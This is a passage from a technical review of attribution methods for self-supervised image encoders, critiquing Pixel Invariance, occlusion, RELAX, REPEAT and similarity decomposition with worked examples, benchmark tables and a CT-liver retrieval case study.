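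If a program sums the cross-entropy over the copies instead of averaging it, the threshold falls to 0.0002 and the penalty hardly restricts the weights. The same setting of 0.2 can therefore give an empty map or a nearly unpenalised one. If the program stops before it reaches the exact solution, part of the map also depends on the starting weights. An exact L1 solution needs no more than 1,000 nonzero weights, about 8% of the total, so its map would normally look like scattered dots. Smoothing, enlargement or early stopping probably contributes to any broad, even patch in a Pixel Invariance map.

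### Instability in LIME-type fits

Results also vary between runs, because each run draws different colours and rectangles for its random copies. Researchers have studied this problem in LIME, which usually has far fewer weights to estimate. *GLIME* (2023) shows two LIME explanations of the same image that differ notably, although each used 16,384 samples and only the random seed changed. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which repeated runs coloured the patches of an image differently. Lee and colleagues then combined the runs into one picture, which makes the disagreement less visible but does not remove its cause.

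*GLIME* attributes most of LIME's instability to an interaction between its weighting of the copies and its penalty on large coefficients. If most copies have weights close to zero, the penalty outweighs the data, and the few influential copies vary from run to run. Pixel Invariance avoids this interaction because it weights every copy equally, but its penalty can still outweigh the data, as the covariance threshold shows.

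An L1 penalty may make the fitted weights less reliable. *S-LIME* (2021) tested this kind of regression by explaining a random forest trained on tabular breast cancer data. Each run drew 1,000 samples and used an L1-penalised regression to select the five most important features. Over 100 runs, only three features appeared consistently. *S-LIME* attributes the inconsistency to random sampling and adds that the L1 penalty makes spurious features more likely. Pixel Invariance also uses 1,000 samples, but to rank thousands of pixels, and neighbouring pixels in a clear sky are almost interchangeable, so its individual weights are probably even less stable. However, this is an inference from tabular data, and averages over a region could be more stable than the weights of single pixels.

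More samples should help, but *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to know how many are needed without repeating the experiment. *OptiLIME* (2020) also names the sampling step as the main source of instability. An analyst could remove that source by erasing rectangles at fixed grid positions, as occlusion does. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) notes that the program LIME uses to divide an image into patches can also be random. Pixel Invariance avoids this second source of variation.

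*Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a review, separates instability from poor fidelity (the linear model's failure to reproduce the original model's behaviour). Both need checking here. Ten runs with different seeds would test stability by showing which regions keep their weights, and would take about three minutes on the GTX 1060. Predicting the similarity of copies not used in the fit would test fidelity. Good predictions still wouldn't single out one map, because the linear model could predict a change in brightness equally well from the sky or the bird.

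### Does a highlighted pixel mean sensitivity or invariance?

Sammani and colleagues say that pixels more sensitive to the transformations get higher weights, but when they discuss the example maps, they treat highlighted pixels as the most invariant ones. These interpretations are opposites, and a two-pixel photograph shows how easily they can be confused.

In the earlier example of a dark bird against a light sky, the standardised pixel values are now −1 for the bird and 1 for the sky, and erased pixels are set to 0. The encoder relies mostly on the bird.

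| Copy | Bird value | Sky value | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing erased | −1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Bird erased | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Sky erased | −1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both erased | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Without the sigmoid and the penalty, one linear model fits all four rows exactly:

$$s=0.3-0.6\,x_{\text{bird}}+0.1\,x_{\text{sky}}.$$

On a map coloured from the lowest weight to the highest, the sky stands out. A reader who takes a high weight to mean sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the encoder depends on the sky. Taking it to mean invariance leads to the right conclusion, but only because the sky is light and the bird is dark in this image. If the bird were light and the sky dark, the bird's weight would be 0.6 and the sky's −0.1, so the bird would stand out even though the encoder behaves in the same way.

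Taking absolute values solves the sign problem in this example, because the bird then scores 0.6 and the sky 0.1, so high values mean sensitivity and low values mean invariance. Scaling pixels from 0 to 1 and using a black fill also makes the bird stand out. If the bird's pixel value is 0.2 and the sky's is 0.8, their weights are 3.0 and 0.125. A highlighted sky can therefore indicate either sensitivity or invariance, depending on how the program scales the pixels and displays the weights.

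The term "invariant pixel" is also ambiguous in a way that no display can resolve. *Learning and Leveraging World Models in Visual Representation Learning* (2024) distinguishes two ways an encoder can be invariant. It can discard the information that a transformation affects, which is the usual focus of contrastive methods, or it can recover the same information from every altered view as from the clean image. If erasing a rectangle of sky barely changes the embedding, the encoder may ignore the sky or may still recognise it from the part that remains. The weight is near zero in both cases. Erasing the entire sky would help distinguish them.

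### Backgrounds and random crops

Sammani and colleagues report that the most invariant pixels often belong to the background, such as the sky around a bird or the sand around a snake. They attribute this to the random crops used in training. When the object is small, one crop may contain it while the other shows only background, or both may show only background. They say the encoder therefore learns to be invariant to the background, which they call a trivial solution.

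Such pairs are common. If a tiny bird is at the exact centre of a square photograph, and two square crops each cover a fifth of the photograph's area at random positions, each crop has about a 65% chance of containing the bird. Exactly one crop contains it in about 45% of pairs, and neither does in about 12%.

It is less clear that these pairs teach the encoder to ignore the background. If one view shows the bird against blue sky and the other shows only blue sky, they share only the sky. A contrastive model also has to distinguish the pair from other photographs, and encoding the sky's colour and texture can help it do so. Crops could therefore make the encoder more dependent on the background, which fits the interpretation of highlighted pixels as sensitive. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2020) finds that MoCo and PIRL, a related method, learn representations that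 are invariant to occlusion. This is consistent with the idea that cropping makes encoders tolerate missing parts, but it does not show that they tolerate losing the background in particular.

The maps provide weak evidence either way. Pixel Invariance doesn't use crops as alterations, so it cannot directly measure how an encoder responds to them. Sky and sand are also often bright, and the L1 penalty tends to favour bright pixels even when the encoder relies on something else. Running the method on an untrained network would be a useful check, because if the sky still stood out, training with random crops could not be the cause. The preprint's test with randomised network weights covers Averaged Transforms and Interaction-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM for pairs of images, but not Pixel Invariance.

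A stronger test would train two encoders on the same photographs, one with ordinary crops and one with crops that always include the main object, and compare how much each responds to removing the background. Sammani and colleagues suggest replacing some augmented pairs with similar photographs found by an image retrieval model such as CLIP. That would reduce the dependence on crops, but the encoder could inherit the retrieval model's biases.

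### What the benchmark scores measure

Pixel Invariance produces one map per photograph, so Sammani and colleagues used only conditional scoring, which alters one image and leaves the other whole. They compared the photograph with ten random augmentations of itself and averaged the results. In the table, insertion and deletion measure similarity instead of class probability. Average drop is the loss of similarity after multiplying the image by its map, and the last column gives the share of cases where this multiplication raises similarity. SimCLRv2 is a later version of SimCLR, and its 2x model has layers twice as wide.

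| Encoder and method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Average drop (lower is better) | Similarity rises (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLRv2 1x, Pixel Invariance | 0.658 | 0.211 | 0.009 | 0.562 |
| SimCLRv2 1x, Grad-CAM | 0.621 | 0.239 | 0.293 | 0.053 |
| SimCLRv2 1x, guided Averaged Transforms | 0.676 | 0.079 | 0.816 | 0.000 |
| SimCLRv2 2x, Pixel Invariance | 0.692 | 0.194 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
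| SimCLRv2 2x, Grad-CAM | 0.663 | 0.213 | 0.303 | 0.059 |
| SimCLRv2 2x, guided Averaged Transforms | 0.726 | 0.069 | 0.794 | 0.001 |
| Barlow Twins, Pixel Invariance | 0.453 | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.558 |
| Barlow Twins, Grad-CAM | 0.561 | 0.179 | 0.431 | 0.114 |
| Barlow Twins, guided Averaged Transforms | 0.702 | 0.069 | 0.939 | 0.002 |

On both SimCLRv2 encoders, Pixel Invariance scores better than Grad-CAM on insertion and deletion. Removing its top pixels lowers similarity fairly quickly, which suggests that high weights mark pixels the encoder needs, contrary to the claim that they mark invariant ones. This evidence is limited because removing scattered pixels can damage an image more than removing a compact area, whatever those pixels show. The preprint's tables don't include a random map, which would help show how much of the drop in similarity comes from this damage.

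On Barlow Twins, Pixel Invariance has the worst insertion and deletion scores of any method in the preprint. This may be because the linear model receives the encoder's standardised pixel values, which can put dark and light pixels that matter equally at opposite ends of the ranking. Another possible reason is that the similarity varies differently across the copies for this encoder. Repeating the fit with pixel values from 0 to 1 would distinguish between these explanations.

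A map that keeps nearly the whole image would do just as well on average drop, where this method scores far better than any other. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) notes that a map of all ones gets the best possible average drop. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) demonstrates the problem using Fake-CAM, whose map is 1 everywhere except for a 0 in the top left corner. Fake-CAM explains nothing about the model, yet it gets almost ideal scores for both average drop and the share of cases in which confidence rises.

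Pixel Invariance could produce such a map through ordinary rescaling. Suppose most weights are zero, the lowest is −0.05 and the highest is 0.01. Rescaling this range to [0, 1] turns zero into $0.05/0.06 \approx 0.83$. Multiplying the photograph by the map then darkens most of it by about 17%, a change that colour jitter has trained the encoder to tolerate.

The other scores fit this explanation. On Barlow Twins, the method ranks pixels worst of all but still has an average drop of 0.000, which is hard to achieve without leaving most of the image intact. The similarity also rises in 56% of cases on two of the three encoders, close to the 50% that tiny, arbitrary changes might produce. The figure is higher on SimCLRv2 2x, at 80%, perhaps because slight darkening brings the photograph closer to some of its augmented copies. Multiplying each photograph by a uniform map with the same average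 value would test the explanation. If the average drop stayed near zero, the score would not depend on where the weights lie.

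## Masking parts of the image and comparing embeddings

Pixel Invariance estimates each pixel's effect with a regression. Masking methods measure effects more directly by hiding part of an image, running the encoder again and recording how much the embedding changes.

The simplest version for two photographs is conditional occlusion, the baseline in both versions of the paper by Sammani and colleagues. It slides the usual 64-pixel square across the first image while the second image stays whole. Each position $r$ gets the score

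$$d_r=s(I_1,I_2)-s\big(I_1^{(r)},I_2\big),$$

where $I_1^{(r)}$ is the first image with the square at $r$. Swapping the images gives the second map.

The square covers about 8% of a 224-pixel image. If it hides a dog's eye, the rest of the head may keep the similarity high, and the map then shows the eye as unimportant even if the encoder normally uses it. In the revision, Sammani and colleagues blame this problem for maps that mark the background as highly important. Rescaling the map for display may also contribute, because even a tiny drop in similarity can then appear in the brightest colour.

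The 2022 preprint includes a variant called context-agnostic occlusion, which aims to score a region independently of its surroundings. The variant's benchmark scores are nearly the same as those of conditional occlusion, and the revision leaves it out. Showing a region alone on a blank canvas removes context most thoroughly, but adding pixels to a black canvas can lead to spurious predictions, according to the preprint's discussion of evaluation.

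### Masking both images at once

Pairwise occlusion hides a region in each image, so that the second image cannot supply what the first one lacks. Testing every combination of 441 positions in each image would take 194,481 comparisons. Sammani and colleagues instead draw 100 random pairs of rectangles, which vary in shape and position and cover 10% to 30% of the image. They then:

1. Compute the similarity of each masked pair.
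2. Apply a softmax to the 100 similarities, which turns them into positive weights that add up to one.
3. Give each pair's weight to only one of its two hidden regions, in the image whose high-level features have the smaller length.

The last step is meant to credit the region that caused the drop. If one rectangle hides a dog's face and the other hides plain background, the face should get the credit. The reasoning is that hiding a strongly activated feature shortens the feature vector.

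The rule doesn't reliably achieve this, because it compares lengths after masking without accounting for the original lengths. Suppose the first image's feature vector has length 10 and the second's has length 20. Hiding background in the first reduces its length to 9.8, and hiding the face in the second reduces its length to 14. The rule credits the background, although hiding it shortened the vector by only 2%, while hiding the face shortened the vector by 30%. Cosine similarity also depends only on direction, so length is a poor guide to it.

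The softmax, as described, also wrongly gives the largest weight to the pair with the highest similarity, whose masks did the least damage. Applying it to the drops in similarity would correct this, but the weights would still be nearly equal. For similarities between 0.6 and 0.9, the largest weight would be at most 35% larger than the smallest, so the map would mostly reflect how often each region received credit.

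A simpler way to assign credit is to compare each masked embedding with the other image's unmasked embedding. This requires no extra encoder runs because the procedure already computes both masked embeddings. If hiding the face alone lowers the similarity by 0.30 and hiding the background alone lowers it by 0.02, the face should get nearly all the credit.

Hiding the same content in both images can also restore their similarity. Suppose both embeddings are $(3,4)$, with the first number for the dog's face and the second for its body. Hiding the face in one image changes its embedding to $(0,4)$ and lowers the cosine from 1 to 0.8. Hiding it in both makes the embeddings equal again, and the cosine returns to 1. Sammani and colleagues observe that removing pixels from both images lowers similarity more slowly than removing them from one. They attribute this to the remaining context, but losing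 the same content from both images would produce the same pattern. In their benchmarks, pairwise occlusion does worse than the conditional baseline on most measures, which they attribute to it giving every pixel in a rectangle the same score.

### RELAX

Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, explain the embedding of a single image. They hide many random parts of it and compare each masked copy with the original. If $M_i$ is the visibility of pixel $i$, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), $h$ is the embedding of the whole image and $\bar h$ that of the masked image, the importance of the pixel is

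$$R_i=\mathbb E\big[s(h,\bar h)\,M_i\big]\approx\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}s(h,\bar h_n)\,M_i(n).$$

The masks follow the design of RISE. For each mask, the program switches each cell of a 7 by 7 grid on or off at random, enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and cuts out a random 224 by 224 window. This produces soft-edged blobs in different positions in each mask. RELAX uses 3,000 masks for each image.

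A pixel that never affects the embedding still gets a positive score. The expectation splits into

$$R_i=\mathbb E[s]\,\mathbb E[M_i]+\mathrm{Cov}(s,M_i).$$

If every pixel is equally likely to be visible, the first term is the same for all of them, so their scores differ only through the covariance. The colours on a RELAX map therefore show only relative importance, and a value of zero doesn't mean that a pixel is unimportant.

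A photograph with four pixels (face, body, lawn and sky) illustrates the estimate. Suppose the similarity to the original is 0.2 when everything is hidden, and that showing the face adds 0.5, the body 0.2, the lawn 0.1 and the sky nothing. Eight masks give the following similarities.

| Visible pixels | Similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2 |
| Lawn, sky | 0.3 |
| Body, sky | 0.4 |
| Body, lawn | 0.5 |
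| Face, sky | 0.7 |
| Face, lawn | 0.8 |
| Face, body | 0.9 |
| All four | 1.0 |

The face is visible in the last four rows, whose similarities add up to 3.4. Dividing by the number of masks, eight, gives the face an importance of 0.425. The experiments with RELAX use a formula that divides instead by the pixel's total visibility, here 4, which gives 0.85. This weighted mean is fairer when random sampling shows some pixels more often than others.

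| Pixel | True contribution | Importance (formula above) | Importance (weighted mean) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.85 | 0.0125 |
| Body | 0.2 | 0.350 | 0.70 | 0.0650 |
| Lawn | 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.0725 |
| Sky | 0 | 0.300 | 0.60 | 0.0750 |

Both versions rank the pixels correctly, but the weighted version gives the irrelevant sky a score of 0.60, which would look substantial to a reader who took it as an absolute measure of importance.

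### Variance and U-RELAX

The last column of the table is RELAX's uncertainty estimate. It measures how widely the similarity varies among the masks that leave a pixel visible:

$$U_i=\frac{\sum_n M_i(n)\,\big(s(h,\bar h_n)-R_i\big)^2}{\sum_n M_i(n)},$$

with $R_i$ as the weighted mean. U-RELAX then sets the importance of every pixel with high variance to zero. In the main experiments, the cut-off is the median variance of the image, so it removes about half the pixels.

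In the four-pixel example, the median is about 0.069. U-RELAX keeps the face and body and removes the lawn and sky, which is also what an analyst would get by keeping the two most important pixels. This is no coincidence. If pixel $j$ adds $\beta_j$ to the similarity and is visible with probability $p$ independently of the others, then

$$R_i=\text{constant}+(1-p)\beta_i,\qquad U_i=p(1-p)\Big(\sum_j\beta_j^2-\beta_i^2\Big).$$

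When the contributions are positive, importance rises and variance falls as $\beta_i$ increases, so the variance adds no information about the ranking. It can add information only when regions interact, for example when a second bird matters only if the first one is hidden.

The published examples partly follow this pattern. In a photograph of two birds, the one in the foreground has high importance and low variance for all three encoders. The one in the background has slightly higher variance, though still low compared with the rest of the picture. U-RELAX removes the background bird from one of the maps because its variance is above the cut-off. This simplifies the map, but the encoder's output may still depend on the bird.

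The variance $U_i$ also doesn't measure how accurately RELAX has estimated a pixel's importance. Drawing more masks makes the estimated mean more precise, but the similarities still vary with what else the masks hide, so $U_i$ converges to a fixed value.

### How many masks are enough

For similarities between 0 and 1, Wickstrøm and colleagues show that a pixel's estimated importance is within $t$ of its true value with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

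$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

The paper states that 3,000 masks give an error below 0.01 with 99% probability. By its own formula, that would take about 26,500 masks, and 3,000 guarantee only an error below about 0.03. This bound applies to one pixel at a time. For all 50,176 pixels of an image at once, the bound rises to about 0.05.

The bound is cautious, and errors measured on ten photographs were far smaller. It assumes that embeddings contain no negative numbers, which holds for the ReLU outputs of a ResNet-50. The cosine can be negative after a projection head or in a vision transformer, and allowing for values down to −1 quadruples the number of masks required. Comparing maps from two independent sets of masks is a more practical check, because it shows which differences between regions are stable.

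### RELAX on three encoders

Wickstrøm and colleagues tested RELAX on three ResNet-50 encoders trained on ImageNet: one with supervision, one with SimCLR and one with SwAV, which matches views to shared prototypes. They drew 1,000 images for each test and repeated the experiment three times. The pointing game measures how often the highest-scoring pixel falls on a labelled object, and relevance rank is the share of top-scoring pixels that do. Monotonicity is a correlation that tests whether pixels with higher scores matter more to a classifier. The pointing game and relevance rank scores below come from PASCAL VOC, a dataset of photographs with labelled objects, and the monotonicity scores come from ImageNet.

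| Method | SimCLR, pointing game (%) | SimCLR, relevance rank (%) | SimCLR, monotonicity | SwAV, pointing game (%) | SwAV, monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 59.9 | 41.2 | 14.8 | 60.0 | 14.6 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.1 | 41.1 | 14.3 | 59.8 | 14.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 58.4 | 40.6 | 15.3 | 59.5 | 14.2 |
| RELAX | 68.7 | 54.2 | 20.2 | 67.8 | 21.3 |
| U-RELAX | 68.6 | 50.7 | 22.9 | 66.7 | 18.3 |

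RELAX clearly beats the gradient methods, but the comparison changes both the attribution method and the quantity being explained. RELAX explains the cosine similarity with the original embedding, while the gradient baselines explain the average of all the embedding's coordinates. Opposite gradients cancel in that average, even when the image activates some coordinates much more strongly than others.

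A later comparison makes the gradient baselines fairer by taking gradients of the dot product between the embedding and a fixed copy of it. On a supervised ResNet-50, guided backpropagation then matches RELAX at 0.86 on one localisation test and scores 0.67 against RELAX's 0.71 on the other. The weak baseline in the original comparison therefore probably accounts for part of RELAX's lead there. Plain gradients still do much worse than RELAX, scoring 0.62 and 0.47 on the two tests.

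The monotonicity results also need caution because the test removes pixels from the input to AlexNet, an older classifier, rather than the input to the encoder that produced the map. A high score shows that the two networks depend on similar regions. U-RELAX improved this score for SimCLR and the supervised encoder but lowered it for SwAV. A map that simply set the less important half of the pixels to zero would be a useful control for these gains.

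Wickstrøm and colleagues also showed 13 people six maps for each of ten photographs and asked which map best matched how they would explain the important content. RELAX received 79 of the 130 votes, U-RELAX 29, the three gradient methods 21 together and a random map 1. These votes measure agreement with human expectations rather than how accurately the maps explain the encoder.

RELAX can also explain image features that don't come from a neural network. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to HOG, a hand-designed description of edge directions. In a picture of a cat on a staircase, SimCLR and SwAV depended mostly on the cat, while much of the HOG map's emphasis was on a cord along the stairs.

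### REPEAT and the certainty that a pixel matters

A pixel's importance score can vary widely even when the pixel is clearly important. Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues (2024), in *REPEAT*, give the example of a map where any score above 2 counts as important. One pixel scores $5.6\pm0.1$ and another $5.6\pm1.2$. The second pixel's scores vary more, but they also stay above 2.

REPEAT therefore runs RELAX ten times with new random masks. In each run $k$, it marks a pixel as important, $I_i(k)=1$, if its score is at least the average of that run's map. It then computes

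$$\bar p_i=\frac1{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}I_i(k)\,\frac{R_i(k)}{\max_j R_j(k)},\qquad U_i=\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i).$$

Without the fraction, $\bar p_i$ would be the share of runs in which the pixel passed the threshold. The uncertainty would be zero for a pixel that always or never passed and would peak at 0.25 for one that passed half the time.

The fraction ranks the important pixels by score, but it conflicts with the method's purpose because a pixel that passes the threshold in all ten runs can still get a high uncertainty. If its score is half the maximum in each run, $\bar p_i=0.5$, which gives the highest possible uncertainty. RELAX's narrow range of scores makes the problem milder in practice. If the body in the four-pixel example stayed just above the threshold in every run, its $\bar p_i$ would be about 0.82 and its uncertainty 0.15, when it should be zero. Calculating uncertainty from the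 unweighted share and importance from the weighted one would solve this.

The uncertainty also depends on how many masks each run uses. With enough masks, all ten runs would give the same map, so no pixel would be above the threshold in some runs and below it in others. REPEAT uses fewer masks, about 1,000 per run, to make the runs more varied. Its uncertainty therefore reflects the sampling procedure as well as the encoder.

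Wickstrøm and colleagues support the smaller number with a new bound based on the observed similarities, which ranged from 0.50 to 0.84 for a ResNet-18. The printed formula gives about 510 masks for an error of 0.035 at 95% confidence, but the paper reports 1,258. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that similarity times visibility can be as low as zero. After correcting for this, an error of 0.04 requires about 810 masks, so 1,000 are enough if similarities never exceed 0.84.

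#### What the REPEAT experiments measure

The main tests use a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, both trained with ImageNet labels, so they provide no direct evidence about self-supervised encoders. The table shows results for the uncertainty maps on PASCAL VOC.

| Method | Sanity check, ResNet-50 | Sanity check, transformer | Complexity, ResNet-50 | Satellite images, ResNet-50 | Satellite images, transformer |
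|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.16 | −0.10 | 10.52 | 0.797 | 0.002 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.17 | −0.19 | 10.44 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| RELAX | −0.08 | −0.07 | 10.82 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| REPEAT | 0.48 | 0.13 | 9.97 | 1.000 | 0.973 |

Complexity is the entropy of an uncertainty map, and lower is better. The maximum for 224 by 224 pixels is $\ln 50{,}176\approx10.82$. RELAX reaches this value, so its uncertainty is spread almost evenly over the image. REPEAT's complexity of 9.97 corresponds to an even spread over about 43% of the pixels. REPEAT sets every pixel below the average to zero, which would produce roughly this value, so its lower complexity comes largely from the threshold.

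The sanity check compares maps from a trained network with maps from a randomised one, and gives a positive score if the randomised network's maps are more complex. RELAX could hardly pass, because its maps for the trained network already have almost the maximum complexity. REPEAT's maps for the trained network are less complex, and their complexity increases when the network is randomised, which is reasonable evidence that REPEAT's uncertainty responds to the learned weights.

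The satellite column tests whether total uncertainty separates ordinary photographs from satellite images, which the encoders were not trained on. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. RELAX's score of 0.000 means it separates the two groups perfectly but in the opposite direction, with lower uncertainty for the satellite images. An analyst could reverse the rule only if they knew in advance which direction to expect. REPEAT fails in the same way on the transformer, scoring 0.001, when small pictures of clothing replace the satellite images. One explanation suggested in the REPEAT paper is that the method confidently rates the black backgrounds as unimportant, which lowers total uncertainty.

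REPEAT's maps locate objects as well as RELAX's, but they are less stable under small changes to the image (0.22 against 0.01, where lower is better). REPEAT also takes about 10,000 encoder runs per image, compared with 3,000 for RELAX. NEM-U, a 2024 method that *REPEAT* cites as related work, reduces the waiting time by training a network to generate explanation masks.

REPEAT may help detect images that have been altered to sabotage contrastive training. Wickstrøm and colleagues applied it to CIFAR-10 images, some of which contained subtle patterns designed for this purpose. Total uncertainty separated altered from clean images with scores of 0.84 to 0.87, compared with 0.56 to 0.62 for total importance. The researchers suggest that the random masks disrupt the pattern, so the importance of its pixels keeps crossing the threshold.

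### Are masked images too unnatural?

Training images rarely contain large blank patches. When a patch covers a dog's face, the embedding may change because the face is missing, because the patch adds an unfamiliar shape, or both. The attribution map assigns the whole change to the hidden pixels.

If the unnatural look of masked images lowers the similarity by the same amount for every mask, it shifts all of RELAX's scores equally and doesn't change their ranking. The ranking can change if the effect depends on position or colour. A black patch creates a much sharper edge on a white wall than on a dark coat, so the wall could seem important even if the encoder never uses it. For encoders that take standardised images, a patch of zeros has the average colour, so it contrasts with very dark areas as well as very bright ones.

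To test the objection, Wickstrøm and colleagues replaced the zeros with random noise that matched the average and spread of pixel values in the dataset. On PASCAL VOC, the pointing-game score fell from 68.7% to 66.6% for SimCLR and barely changed for SwAV (67.8% against 67.7%). Across all encoders and location scores, the difference was at most 3 points. They conclude that any shift in the inputs did not affect the explanations.

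That conclusion is too strong. Two maps can have the same highest pixel, or the same share of top pixels on an object, and still differ elsewhere. Independent noise is also unlike anything in a natural photograph, so agreement between the two fills could reflect a shared problem. A better test would correlate the maps pixel by pixel and add a more natural-looking fill.

Changing the shape of the masks had a more visible effect. In one example, hiding random pixels did not produce a useful map because it did not remove whole parts of the object. Hiding square blocks worked only when their size suited the object. The 7 by 7 grid has a similar limitation because its cells are 32 pixels wide, which is too large to isolate something as small as a distant bird's beak.

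Choosing a fill involves a trade-off. Sammani and colleagues remove pixels by setting them to a constant, because a model can still recognise the context in a blurred region. When they add pixels back, they start from a blurred image rather than a black one, which could be too far from the training data. An analyst using RELAX can similarly make one map with zeros and another with blur. If a region stands out in both, its score is less likely to be due to the fill.

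### Retrieving CT images of the liver

*A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval* (Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues, 2022) uses RELAX to examine a search system for CT scans. A physician submits one slice of a scan, and the system returns the slices with the most similar embeddings. The encoder is a ResNet-50 initialized with ImageNet weights and trained further on CT slices with SimSiam.

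The group added one augmentation designed for livers. It makes two views of a CT slice by keeping different ranges of Hounsfield units, which measure how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays. One view keeps 50 to 150 units, which leaves the liver and a few other organs visible, and the other keeps −200 to 300. Matching the two views should encourage the encoder to use what remains in both. Precision below is the average share of the top five results that are relevant. Liver overlap compares the highest-scoring pixels with a physician's outline of the liver.

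| Dataset and encoder | Precision (%) | Liver overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decathlon, ImageNet only | 79.4 | 5.0 |
| Decathlon, standard SimSiam | 87.7 | 13.6 |
| Decathlon, with liver augmentation | 89.1 | 16.2 |
| Norwegian hospital, ImageNet only | 80.7 | 4.3 |
| Norwegian hospital, standard SimSiam | 84.1 | 17.5 |
| Norwegian hospital, with liver augmentation | 85.1 | 17.5 |

Training on CT images improved both measures, but the liver augmentation added little. It increased overlap on Decathlon, a public dataset, by about the size of the spread between training runs, and it gave no gain on the hospital's scans. The overlap figures also have no chance level for comparison. If the number of top pixels equals the liver's area, a random map's overlap would on average equal the liver's share of the image, so 16% could be close to chance on slices where the liver is large.

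The maps suggested reasons for particular results. With the ImageNet encoder, two of the five slices retrieved for one query contained no liver, and the maps highlighted the spine and ribs. This makes sense for a network that had not been trained on CT scans and may rely on hard edges. In a separate case study of one patient, the trained system retrieved the same five earlier slices that a physician had chosen, but in a different order.

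The most useful map came from a search with a perfect precision score. All five retrieved slices contained the liver, but the maps highlighted the kidneys, which often appear in the same slices. The system could therefore fail for a patient who has had a kidney removed. Masking makes this explanation easy to check, because one can hide the kidneys in the query, search again and see whether the results change. The fill needs care here as well, because a black patch in a CT image can look like a pocket of gas.

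## Attributing similarity to pairs of regions

Separate attribution maps of two dog pictures cannot show whether the encoder matched head with head or head with paws. Masking one picture at a time cannot show this either, because it measures how much a region contributes to the match with the whole of the other picture.

To see what the maps leave out, divide each picture into two regions. Let the encoder give the first picture's head and paws the feature vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the second picture's head and paws $b_1$ and $b_2$. A ResNet-50 ends with average pooling, which takes the mean of the vectors at all positions. The dot product of the two pooled embeddings is then

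$$\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\cdot\frac{b_1+b_2}{2}=\frac14\big(a_1\cdot b_1+a_1\cdot b_2+a_2\cdot b_1+a_2\cdot b_2\big).$$

Each of the four cross terms belongs to one pair of regions. With $a_1=(2,0)$ and $a_2=(0,2)$, three different second pictures give the following terms, already divided by 4.

| Second picture's head and paws | Head–head | Head–paws | Paws–head | Paws–paws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
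| (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 2) and (2, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |

A map of one picture scores each region by summing its cross terms with all the regions of the other picture, as *GPEX, A Framework For Interpreting Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) does to compute a location's contribution. Here every region of both pictures scores 1 in all three rows, so the two maps are the same whether the encoder matched heads with heads or heads with paws.

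Real images have far more cross terms: two 7 by 7 feature grids have 2,401, while the two maps together contain 98 numbers. Two 224-pixel images have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels, so a method that keeps the pairs also needs a way to store and display them.

### Similarity decomposition

Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks*, compute these sums directly from the feature grid. Let $a_p$ now be the first image's feature vector at position $p$ of $P$, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ the pooled embeddings. Then

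$$\cos(h_1,h_2)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{a_p\cdot h_2}{P\,\lVert h_1\rVert\,\lVert h_2\rVert}.$$

Each term is the score of one position, and the scores add up exactly to the cosine. The method needs one forward pass per image and no gradients, so it avoids the problem of cosine gradients summing to zero. It also extends to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature, by assigning all the credit for that value to the position that supplied it.

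Because the sums are exact, a user can search by region. For example, they can select an archway in a photograph of a landmark, add up the scores inside it for each image in a database, and rank the images by how well they match that part alone.

Stylianou and colleagues worked with image pairs, but their networks were trained on labelled images of landmarks, faces and hotel rooms. Across 1,000 same-class pairs of faces, the ten most important features accounted for less than 30% of the similarity, so showing only a few features would miss most of it. Two face networks that differed only in their pooling relied on different regions. In one photograph, the map for average pooling highlighted the glasses, while the map for max pooling highlighted the shape of the eyebrows.

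With average pooling, keeping the cross terms would require no further encoder runs. An analyst only has to replace $h_2$ with the second image's vector at position $q$, which gives each pair of positions the score

$$\frac{a_p\cdot b_q}{P^2\,\lVert h_1\rVert\,\lVert h_2\rVert}.$$

These scores also add up to the cosine. A viewer could click on the first dog's head and see which parts of the second picture it matches. But the result is exact only for grid positions. In a deep network, the vector at one position depends on a large part of the image, so a high score over the dog's head may partly come from the pixels around it.

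In their 2023 revision, Sammani and colleagues object that the method works only for models that compare pooled features directly. Two-view models compare the outputs of a projection head, where much of their invariance arises. The projection head contains a ReLU, so its output can't simply be split into contributions from each region. Suppose one unit in the projection head would receive an input of 3 from the dog's head alone and −1 from the paws alone. Pooling averages these to 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying the ReLU to each region separately gives 3 and 0, which average to 1.5.

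An analyst can get around this by recording which units are active for the pooled input and using the same on-off pattern for every region. In the example, the contributions are then 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1. If $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for the rest, SimCLR's head gives

$$z=W^{(2)}DW^{(1)}h=\frac1P\sum_p W^{(2)}DW^{(1)}a_p,$$

so the decomposition is exact after the head too. Heads with constant terms leave a remainder that belongs to no region.

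### Interaction-CAM

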